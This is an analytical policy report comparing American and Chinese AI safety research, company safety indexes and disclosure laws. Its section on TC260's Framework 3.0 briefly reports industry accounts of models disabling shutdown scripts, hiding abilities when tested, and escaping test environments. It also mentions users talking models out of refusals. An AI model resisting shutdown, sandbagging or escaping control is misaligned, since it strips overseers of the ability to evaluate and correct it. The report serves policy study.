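According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), repairs have since restored the links to institutions for about 20 million works. Analysts who downloaded the data before and after the repairs could get different national totals from the same papers. It is unknown whether this favors the US or China, because that depends on where each country's researchers publish. ETO is partly protected because it draws on other sources and matches the affiliations itself.

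### Joint papers and researchers who move

ETO assigns papers to countries by where their authors work, so a researcher who moves abroad adds to the totals of two countries. If an author at the University of Texas later moves to Tokyo, the old papers still count as American and the new ones count as Japanese. This makes sense for measuring where research happens, but it's less useful for claims about what Chinese or American people value, because the same person can contribute to both totals over a career.

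Giving each country full credit for joint papers is one of the smaller problems with publication counts. In the bias data from Shrestha and colleagues, 13 papers had both American and Chinese authors. They made up more than a fifth of China's 60 papers but only 3% of America's 389. If the same fraction of China's safety papers in ETO's database had American co-authors, and each country received half the credit, the ratio of American to Chinese papers would rise from about 1.75 to 1.84.

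The choice of which authors to count can change the ranking when two countries are close. In the bias data, Britain led China by 79 papers to 60 when every author was counted. China led by 51 to 47 when the count included only the first author, who usually does most of the work.

Dividing credit between authors doesn't always settle which country should get it. Hung notes that some researchers hold posts in two countries, and the database may not treat them consistently. A professor with appointments in Boston and Shanghai could count for the United States, China or both.

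### Citations and the pressure to publish

Citation counts are also biased, because researchers tend to cite work from their own country. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2024), in *Paper Tiger?*, compared how often researchers do this with how often they would be expected to, given how much their country publishes. They found that China had the strongest home bias of any major country in nearly all the fields they studied. After they corrected for this bias, China ranked fourth in the world for citations, behind the US, Britain and Germany.

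Their study covers science in general, so the size of home bias in AI safety is unknown. If it's similar, China's average number of citations per safety paper overstates its influence abroad. However, ETO's database lacks Chinese journals and so misses the citations in them, which lowers China's average. Home bias can arise without bad faith, because people cite the papers they know about, and language and professional contacts affect which papers those are.

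A few highly cited papers can also distort a country's average. The bias papers had a mean of 93.5 citations but a median of nine, because a few famous papers received most of the citations. American papers had a median of 13, behind those of Canada (21), Austria (19), Spain (17) and Britain (14). ETO reports means, so a national figure can depend heavily on one company. Google's 119 top-cited safety articles average 540 citations each and account for about a sixth of the citations to all top-cited American articles, although they are 7% of the articles.

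Rewards for publishing raise the number of papers without necessarily adding much knowledge. For years, Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for articles in international journals, until the education and science ministries told them to stop in 2020. American academics rarely get such bonuses, but a long list of publications helps them win jobs and tenure. These incentives apply to every subject, so they distort a country's total number of papers more than the share that concerns safety.

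### Safety papers that measure capability

Some work labeled as safety research mostly tracks how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested this for benchmarks, the standard question sets used to score models. They combined the results of ordinary capability tests into one score for each of several dozen models, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, so a developer could improve its safety results just by building a bigger model. The title refers to presenting such gains as progress on safety.

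A publication count gives a paper introducing one of these benchmarks the same weight as a paper on detecting deception. However, a property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors about medicines is safer in a clinic, whatever the reason. The correlation also depends on which models are tested, and those in the study are now old. Not every benchmark had the problem, so the finding doesn't justify dismissing all of this research.

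Under ETO's rules, a paper whose main evidence of value is better benchmark scores is less likely to count as safety research. But the classifier uses only basic information such as the title and abstract, and authors have a reason to mention safety there if funders and conferences favor it. Nobody seems to have compared how often this happens in different countries, so it would be wrong to adjust either country's count for it.

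### What papers reveal about developers

Even a perfect count of published papers would show only part of what companies do. ETO's ranking of companies by safety papers for 2019 to 2024 is a good example:

| Company | Country | Safety articles |
|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | 363 |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 |
| IBM | United States | 241 |
| Amazon | United States | 194 |
| Tencent | China | 162 |
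| Alibaba | China | 125 |
| Meta | United States | 124 |
| Robert Bosch | Germany | 93 |
| Nvidia | United States | 83 |
| Baidu | China | 76 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the ranking, so ETO can have recorded no more than 76 safety articles for either in six years. Bosch, which makes car parts, is eighth. ETO's definition of safety research includes studying whether an automatic braking system will work in fog, which Bosch has good reasons to do. But few people who worry about frontier AI would conclude that Bosch does more to reduce its risks than Anthropic does.

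The odd ranking has several causes. Larger, older companies employ more researchers and have had more years to publish, while Anthropic was founded only in 2021. Frontier developers also put many of their results in blog posts and in the documents they release with models, which an academic database may not include. ETO doesn't group subsidiaries with their parent companies, so a company whose laboratories publish under different names may have too low a count. Counting papers by searching titles for keywords and company websites for links also misses relevant work.

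The list suggests a difference between the countries. Its six American companies together have 1,331 papers, or 11% of the American total, and its three Chinese companies have 363, or 5% of the Chinese total. But the list doesn't show how much unpublished safety work the companies do.

There may be a lot of this hidden work. Semafor, reporting on the first edition, noted that much of Google's and Microsoft's safety research predated ChatGPT, and that large technology companies had since begun to publish less. Hung cites evidence that leading American researchers have been leaving universities for companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If so, American publication counts could fall even as American researchers did more research. Chinese companies also keep findings private. ETO acknowledges that it cannot tell how much unpublished research exists, and it has no access to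 military work.

Companies also have an incentive to publish flattering results and withhold embarrassing ones. For example, a company may publish a method that makes models refuse dangerous requests but withhold a finding that users can talk its own product out of refusing. Publication counts omit withheld findings, so a company that publishes embarrassing results may rank no higher than one that publishes only flattering ones.

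Published research also leaves gaps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five American AI companies and six American universities. Corporate research had shifted toward alignment and testing models before release, and away from problems after release, such as bias. The companies hold most of the data on how people use their products, so outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Because the sample was American, it can't show whether Chinese companies have the same priorities.

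University papers have a weaker link to products. When a laboratory at Tianjin University publishes a test for power-seeking, this shows that someone in China knows how to build one, but not that DeepSeek or Alibaba runs it before a release. A paper from Carnegie Mellon is no better evidence about OpenAI. Company names on a paper can also mislead. Shrestha and colleagues found that Google's share among the leading institutions in general fairness research was 18.6% when they counted all authors, but 9.6% when they counted only first authors. Google staff often join projects that academics lead, and the resulting papers may not describe anything Google does with its own models.

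### Where counts are still useful

Counts can be trusted somewhat when they come from the same edition of one database, because many errors then affect both sides of the comparison. In the Almanac's latest edition, China has 19% of the world's papers on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, and the US has 18%. In AI for medicine, China has 15% and the US 21%, or about 0.7 Chinese papers for every American one. In safety, the ratio is about 0.6. A fault in matching Chinese affiliations should lower China's count in all three fields, so its weaker position in safety is probably not just a result of bad affiliation data, at least among papers in English.

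The first edition shows the same pattern. According to Semafor, about 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 were on safety, compared with 1% of Chinese ones. These figures predate the revision, and the broad definition of safety, which includes many papers on bias, probably favors the US. Still, these problems probably don't explain all of a fivefold difference.

Counts can also show what researchers study. In the bias data, countries differed in their choice of topics by more than chance would explain, though the effect was only weak to moderate. Counts also give a rough idea of capacity. Concordia found that eight of its 11 groups had a senior author with a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference, or a place among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. China evidently has capable people working on frontier safety, and its companies could hire them.

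ETO tells readers not to use the Almanac on its own to decide which country is ahead, or to draw definitive conclusions about China's research output.

It would help most if ETO recalculated its earlier editions with the current data and published the results year by year. It could also state how many articles have no country, and give each country's share of the rest. Neither step requires new research. An analyst could address the problem of definition by publishing separate totals for bias, robustness and frontier safety. ETO already uses a language model to identify papers about language models and chips, so it could try the same for safety. People could then check a sample from each country to see whether error rates differ between countries.

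Adding Chinese-language journals would require cooperation from the operators of the Chinese databases that hold them. Until then, a researcher in China with access could count safety papers in a few leading journals to get some idea of how many ETO misses. For companies, it would help to trace individual papers into products. When a developer releases a model, an analyst could check whether the documentation cites published safety methods and whether the developer reports having used them.

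## Company disclosures and the indexes that grade them

Two American groups score many companies on their system cards, safety frameworks and other public documents. American companies average higher in both sets of scores, but the size of their lead depends heavily on which companies an analyst includes and who supplied the information.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The broader of the two is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, from July 2026, covers five American companies, three Chinese companies and France's Mistral.

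FLI's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.
- Current harms covers benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks covers a company's published policy for managing severe risks.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
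- Governance and accountability covers company structure and whistleblowing.
- Information sharing covers technical transparency, voluntary commitments and the company's stance on regulation.

Most of the evidence came from public documents. FLI also sent the companies a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu) answered it.

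Seven researchers and governance experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew. FLI sets no fixed weights for the indicators, so one reviewer can treat a lack of outside testing as decisive while another gives more weight to the company's own tests. FLI converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

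FLI acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also says it can't verify what companies claim about themselves, and warns that a focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

### Averages by country

The table gives the July 2026 scores alongside those from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

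| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | Both times |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 | Both times |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | July only |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | Neither time |
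| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | December only |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | Neither time |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | No |

In July the five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the American average falls to 1.33. Without Google DeepMind as well, it falls to 0.99. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so even calling it American is a choice.)

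Dropping the first two removes a little under half of the gap between the countries, which is less than Cognitive Revolution's notes suggested. Dropping all three removes about three-quarters of the gap.

However, those three are most of the American sample, so it would be odd to treat them as outliers. Whether to include them depends on the claim. They are the evidence that the companies with the best public record on safety are American, and FLI's scores support that claim. xAI is a serious problem for the broader claim that American companies in general are more careful, because it scored lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba. The American scores span 2.01 points, almost twice the gap between the two national averages, so a company's nationality is a poor guide to its grade.

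The Chinese average also depends on just three companies. If FLI had graded a fourth Chinese developer and given it the same score as Meta, the average would have risen from 0.74 to 0.89. FLI chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, with some allowance for region. It kept DeepSeek in the July edition although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. DeepSeek's low score may partly reflect this gap in capability.

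In December, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored between 0.98 and 1.17, and nationality made almost no difference among them. The other three companies, all American, scored far higher. By July, the same five ranged from 0.47 to 1.32. The American average had slipped from 1.87 to 1.78, while the Chinese average had dropped from 1.04 to 0.74. DeepSeek accounted for about 60% of the Chinese drop.

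DeepSeek's practices are unlikely to have become half as good in seven months, so some of the change probably comes from the grading. FLI added indicators on major incidents and military use, two reviewers left the panel, and one joined. In risk assessment, the three Chinese companies' grades fell from D or D+ to F. Reviewers may also expect more as models become more capable, which would lower the marks of a company that changed nothing.

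### The survey and the ranking

In each edition, the five companies that answered FLI's survey took the top five places. Meta answered for the first time in July and rose from sixth to fourth. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which didn't.

There are several possible reasons for this. Answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so it earns credit directly. The answers also give reviewers evidence about practices that a company hasn't published. And a company that takes safety seriously may be more willing to spend staff time on a questionnaire about it. These effects can't be separated using the scores. Four of the five American companies answered in July, compared with one of the three Chinese companies, so some of the gap between the countries may reflect willingness to cooperate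 with an American non-profit.

Mistral didn't answer either. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, saying that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times". Mistral told AFP that the index didn't suit its approach to developing models. AFP notes that Mistral lets users download and modify its models, unlike many of its competitors. But the three Chinese companies also release open models and scored higher than Mistral.

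### Where American companies lead

FLI's letter grades for each company in each domain show where the American lead comes from. The averages below are approximate because they use these letters rather than the reviewers' original grades.

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
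| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The American companies' lead almost disappears in the current harms domain, which depends least on what companies publish about themselves. Much of its evidence comes from outside tests and news reports of incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, ahead of Meta and xAI.

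This suggests that the overall gap in FLI's index is mostly a gap in documentation. It doesn't prove that Chinese and American products are equally safe, because OpenAI, Google and Meta lost marks over lawsuits and press reports about harm to users, and similar harm in China might leave less of a public record.

Documentation still matters, because outsiders can't check a test they have never heard of. In risk assessment, the Chinese companies failed because they offered reviewers little or nothing to assess. The leading American companies described how they tested their models and which outsiders had helped, but FLI's reviewers found large gaps in their work. None of the nine companies had run a controlled experiment on whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished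 their work only after its staff had used the model widely for some time.

### Stanford's transparency index

The second index measures transparency in general, of which safety is only a part. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators. The project is based at Stanford University and includes researchers from Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A company gets a point for each item it discloses adequately, such as the size of its training data or the results of risk tests before release. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

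Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The team then sent each company its scores, and the corrections and new disclosures that followed raised the average by almost ten points. Companies get points for disclosing information, whatever it shows, so a company that reported a poor safety test result would get the same point as one that reported a good result.

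| Company | Country | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 95 | Company |
| Writer | United States | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | United States | 46 | Stanford's team |
| Google | United States | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | United States | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | Stanford's team |
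| Meta | United States | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | Stanford's team |
| Mistral | France | 18 | Stanford's team |
| Midjourney | United States | 14 | Stanford's team |
| xAI | United States | 14 | Stanford's team |

(In places, the paper gives lower scores for Anthropic and Meta, 43 and 28, but only the scores in the table produce its published average.)

The nine American companies average 43 and the two Chinese companies 29. IBM alone accounts for almost half of that gap, since the American average without it is 36.5. IBM's assessed model, Granite, is small and cost about $10 million to build. Its customers are businesses, which have good reasons to ask what went into a model before building a product on it. IBM's score shows that a company can be very open if it chooses, but it is weak evidence of how American frontier companies handle dangerous models.

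A fairer comparison with FLI's index uses the seven companies that appear in both. In Stanford's scores, the five American companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) average 33 and the two Chinese ones 29, a difference of about 4% of the scale. DeepSeek scored higher than Meta. In FLI's December edition, published the same month, the two groups differed by about 20% of the scale. American frontier companies therefore have a clear lead in documents about safety, but only a slight one in transparency about their models and business as a whole.

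Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two averages are hard to compare because Wan and colleagues changed 91 of the 100 indicators, made some of them stricter, and graded several companies for the first time. The individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral, whose score fell from 55 to 18, went from an open-weight flagship model to a closed one. Seven of the nine companies graded in both years lost points. There appears to be no 2026 edition yet, so the Chinese scores cover only DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, both now old.

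### Reports that Stanford wrote for the companies

Stanford CRFM prefers companies to write their own reports for its transparency index. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the 23 companies asked that year agreed, or 30%, down from 74% a year earlier. No Chinese company agreed. Zhipu didn't reply, and Baidu and 01.AI declined, but so did the American companies Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

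For six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, Stanford's team searched for public information and wrote the reports itself. Those six scored 25 on average, compared with 54 for the companies that wrote their own reports.

A company that writes its own report can publish new information in it, while Stanford's team can only search for what is already public and sometimes misses it. The team also had an AI agent search for the same information. For Alibaba, the agent found relevant material on 16 indicators that the human searchers had missed, and the humans found material on 16 others that the agent had missed. The final report included both sets of findings. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching for the two Chinese companies, which should have reduced the language problem.

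Comparing only the companies whose reports Stanford wrote reverses the national ranking. DeepSeek and Alibaba average 29, while Anthropic, Midjourney and xAI average 25. These groups are tiny, and Midjourney makes image generators rather than chatbots, so the averages don't show that Chinese companies are more transparent. But the reversal shows that Stanford's data can't support a confident claim that American companies are more transparent either.

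The method of reporting doesn't explain the whole difference in scores, because companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable weights or a change log, so a company's own report shouldn't help much. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. This difference is much smaller than in the full index, so I suspect a large part of the overall difference comes from who wrote the report.

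### Open weights and openness about safety

Stanford's results only partly support the argument that Chinese developers are more open because many of them release open weights. The table gives the share of points that six companies earned for four kinds of information.

| Company | Weights of assessed model | Basic model information | Risks | Safeguards | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
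| Alibaba | Open | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | Open | 75% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Google | Closed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0% | 60% | 80% | 71% |

The companies that release their model weights disclosed far more about how their models are built. The companies that keep their weights closed disclosed more about safeguards and monitoring, and two of them disclosed much more about risks. Meta's disclosures resemble DeepSeek's more than OpenAI's, which suggests that the business model matters as well as the country.

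Open weights help safety research because anyone can test the model without permission and repeat the test later on the same model. But the weights don't show which dangers the developer looked for before release, what it found, or whether anyone argued for a delay. And once people have copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw them if a serious problem is found later.

DeepSeek's disclosure has been uneven. It released R1 in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed paper about it in Nature that September. After reviewers commented, the team added material on training data and safety. The paper rates the safety of the model itself as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and says that adding DeepSeek's separate risk-control system makes it safer. The paper is useful and fairly candid, and few American companies have put a flagship model through peer review. But it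 came eight months after the release, and people who download the weights don't automatically get the risk-control system.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to publish safety test results regularly. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, it apparently published no results from pre-release safety tests. That month, FLI recommended that DeepSeek and Alibaba publish system cards and basic model evaluations.

Z.ai has disclosed somewhat more. FLI credited it in December with letting outside testers publish their results uncensored, and in July with some measures against threats from models used inside the company. Z.ai also reportedly released GLM-5.3 in stages. This is a sensible precaution for open weights because testers can look for problems while the model can still be recalled. But companies also stagger releases for commercial reasons, so the staged release would be stronger evidence of caution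 if Z.ai published what it tested at each stage and what result would have stopped the release.

Five of ten leading Chinese developers reportedly publish some safety evaluations. Wan and colleagues used a stricter standard, giving a point only to companies that tested a model's risks before release and published the results at release. Three of the nine American companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) earned the point, as did AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and Meta did not. A looser rule that accepted any published test would produce higher figures for both countries, so the Chinese five out of ten is not directly comparable with the American three out of nine.

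### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A simpler check is whether companies have published what they promised to. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

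By the end of 2025, METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had listed published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories:

| Country | Signatories | With a published framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI) |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 (Naver) |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 (G42) |
| Canada | 1 | 1 (Cohere) |
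| France | 1 | 0 |

The Chinese signatories were Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no framework when FLI collected its evidence in 2026. These missing frameworks are a clearer difference between countries than the overall grades, because the companies chose to make the promise and anyone can look for the document. In China, however, Shanghai AI Lab, which both develops models and studies their safety, published a risk-management framework with Concordia AI in July 2025.

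A published safety framework doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it. FLI's reviewers judged Anthropic's to be the most detailed, with defined thresholds and an officer responsible for the policy. But they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group. xAI's framework sets thresholds but doesn't specify who must act when a model crosses one, so the reviewers considered them effectively non-binding.

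In FLI's index, xAI got a D for its framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- without having one, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Counting frameworks alone would show a complete divide between the index's five American companies and its three Chinese ones, but would miss how little xAI's document adds.

### Do the indexes favour Western habits?

American companies have faced few binding rules on AI safety, so they have tended to publish their own policies. Chinese companies answer to regulators and may see less reason to explain themselves to the public. An index built on public documents could therefore give Chinese companies lower scores for working under a different regulatory system.

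Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their indicators may rest on American or Western assumptions, and that Chinese companies may have other ways of working with their government. FLI gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese law, technical standards and draft rules for each domain, so that they can interpret a missing policy in context. This had some effect on the grades. FLI says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than leadership by the companies. The next section covers what companies must tell regulators.

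I don't think this adjustment is enough. The summaries describe what the rules require, but not what a particular company tested or filed. FLI also lets each reviewer decide how much credit the rules deserve, and it doesn't publish scores without the adjustment, so readers can't tell how much the adjustment changed them. Six of the seven reviewers work in North America or Britain, and one, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

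The choice of indicators is also a problem. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation, including reports to a G7 process, a European code of practice and FLI's own survey. China isn't in the G7, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the graded companies from outside Europe and the United States had signed the European code. The panel also described complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" in a company's strategy for existential safety. That criticism may be fair, but it depends on the assumption that companies should have their own strategy, and the two systems differ on that point.

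The objection has limits too. According to FLI's summary, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. Chinese regulation therefore can't explain why a company publishes nothing about whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company might have tested for this privately, but the law doesn't appear to have required it. Two non-Western companies, Naver and G42, also published frameworks, while Mistral, a Western company, did not.

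A better adjustment would probably narrow the gap in governance and information sharing much more than the gap in risk assessment. FLI could test this with little effort by publishing a second set of scores that excludes its survey and the voluntary commitments. It could also ask companies to show reviewers their regulatory filings in confidence, although Chinese companies that ignore the survey might refuse.

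The *Global Index for AI Safety* (February 2025) rates how ready countries are to deal with AI safety, instead of grading companies. It comes from the AGILE Index, a Beijing project led by Yi Zeng, who also sits on FLI's panel. A country index can give China credit for its regulations, which a company index mostly misses. But a country's readiness is a poor guide to how its companies score. FLI describes the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation, yet the only EU company in FLI's index came last.

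## What developers must tell governments and the public

The company indexes mostly don't cover what companies tell regulators. To account for this, a researcher has to find out what each country's law requires developers to test, who receives the results, and how much of them the public sees. China's main rules give officials a lot of access to a chatbot before its launch and the public almost none, while California's law does roughly the reverse.

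### Registering a chatbot in China

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the best description of how this works in practice. It draws on official documents and on interviews, held from April to June 2024, with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The lawyers said the procedures kept changing, so some details may be out of date.

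A company usually starts with a simple algorithm registration, which regulators created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. The registration is largely a formality in which the company reports the type of service and algorithm and submits a self-assessment.

A product aimed at the public then needs a second, much harder registration. The company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that provincial officials can try the model before launch, though some lawyers said the CAC hands the testing to outside agencies. If the officials don't like the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again until they are satisfied.

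Sources disagree about how the provincial and national offices divide the work. Some provinces may test models themselves while others just forward the documents to the national office. After approval, the provincial office announces the registration, and the national office periodically publishes a combined list.

Scholars disagree about whether this registration requirement amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies only had to register their assessments. Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's account supports Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots, because the Cyberspace Administration of China can keep them offline.

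The CAC's lists show only successful registrations. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* reports 302 registered services by the end of 2024, plus 105 locally registered applications that used registered models. The CAC was still releasing lists in early 2026, but it doesn't publish the test files or the number of companies that gave up. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said a company can't really fail, because it can always revise its model and try again. Researchers therefore can't calculate a failure rate or distinguish a model that passed on the first attempt from one that needed six rounds.

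China's filing rules cover companies that offer generative AI through an API as well as those that run their own chatbot, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina. But the rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so it isn't clear that a developer that only posts a model's weights for download has to register.

### What the Chinese tests cover

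Companies base their self-assessments on the *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Most of TC260's AI standards are formally voluntary, but in practice companies need to meet these requirements to register, because officials use them to judge services. TC260 later turned the requirements into a recommended national standard, which took effect in November 2025.

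The 2024 text lists 31 risks: eight under "core socialist values", nine about discrimination, five about commercial violations such as leaked trade secrets, seven about individual rights such as privacy, and two about accuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group is the most political and makes up about a quarter of the list, but even it includes terrorism and obscenity alongside subversion and separatism.

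However, the political group gets extra weight. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance consultancy, reports that the list of blocked keywords must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk in the political group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. Companies also need at least 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all questions on those subjects.

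A developer could pass all of this without learning whether its model can help someone make a pathogen. Under the general provisions, providers should pay close attention to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and the use of AI to make biological weapons. But the provisions set no test or pass mark for any of these risks, although they do for banned political content.

### TC260's Framework 3.0

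Chinese officials say much more about extreme risks in non-binding documents. The most important is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the committee wrote under the CAC's guidance and released on 14 September 2026.

*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes how loss of control has become more prominent with each edition of the framework. The 2024 edition accepted that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

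The 2026 edition treats some of this as a present problem, citing industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities after recognising a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. The preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that people might become unable to predict or control its progress. One appendix explains how to manage the risks of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

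Biological misuse has had less attention. The 2024 and 2025 editions both listed the danger that AI could spread knowledge of biological weapons. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean opinion column, says the 2026 edition includes all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans. Official interest has been uneven. According to AI Safety in China, China's arms control white paper warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but did not address AI's role in biological weapons. In September 2026 the same newsletter reported that the CAC had flagged risks where AI and biology meet.

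The framework's list of risks also shows how broad *anquan* can be. The safety risks that TC260 considers inherent in AI include the danger that some countries will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. An analyst's count of the risks in the document would therefore include American trade policy.

In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from Chinese state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework isn't mandatory but gives regulators a basis for judging companies. It can also lead to firmer rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a plan TC260 published in January 2025 for writing standards to implement the framework's first edition.

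Agents are the most likely subject of binding rules on loss of control. Reuters reports that the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy in May 2026 that requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world. If the final text specifies tests for loss of control, companies will have to run them, but the public might not see the results.

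### Laws elsewhere

The table compares China's registration rules with four other laws that require developers to assess risks.

| Law | Applies from | What developers must assess | Who receives the results | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | August 2023 | Mainly the content of answers and training data | The CAC | Names of approved services |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Systemic risks of the most capable models | The EU's AI Office | A summary of training data, and sometimes of safety work |
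| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Catastrophic risks, under the developer's own framework | The public, and a state office for internal use | The framework and a summary of results |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Risks of the largest models | The science ministry | Notices and labels for users |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public and a state office | The framework and a summary of results |

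California's law requires developers to publish more than any other law already in force. It applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risks include help with biological weapons and a model's escape from its developer's control, if either could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

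Some of what Californian developers report stays private. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and must normally report serious incidents to it within 15 days. The public gets only anonymised annual summaries of incidents. Companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

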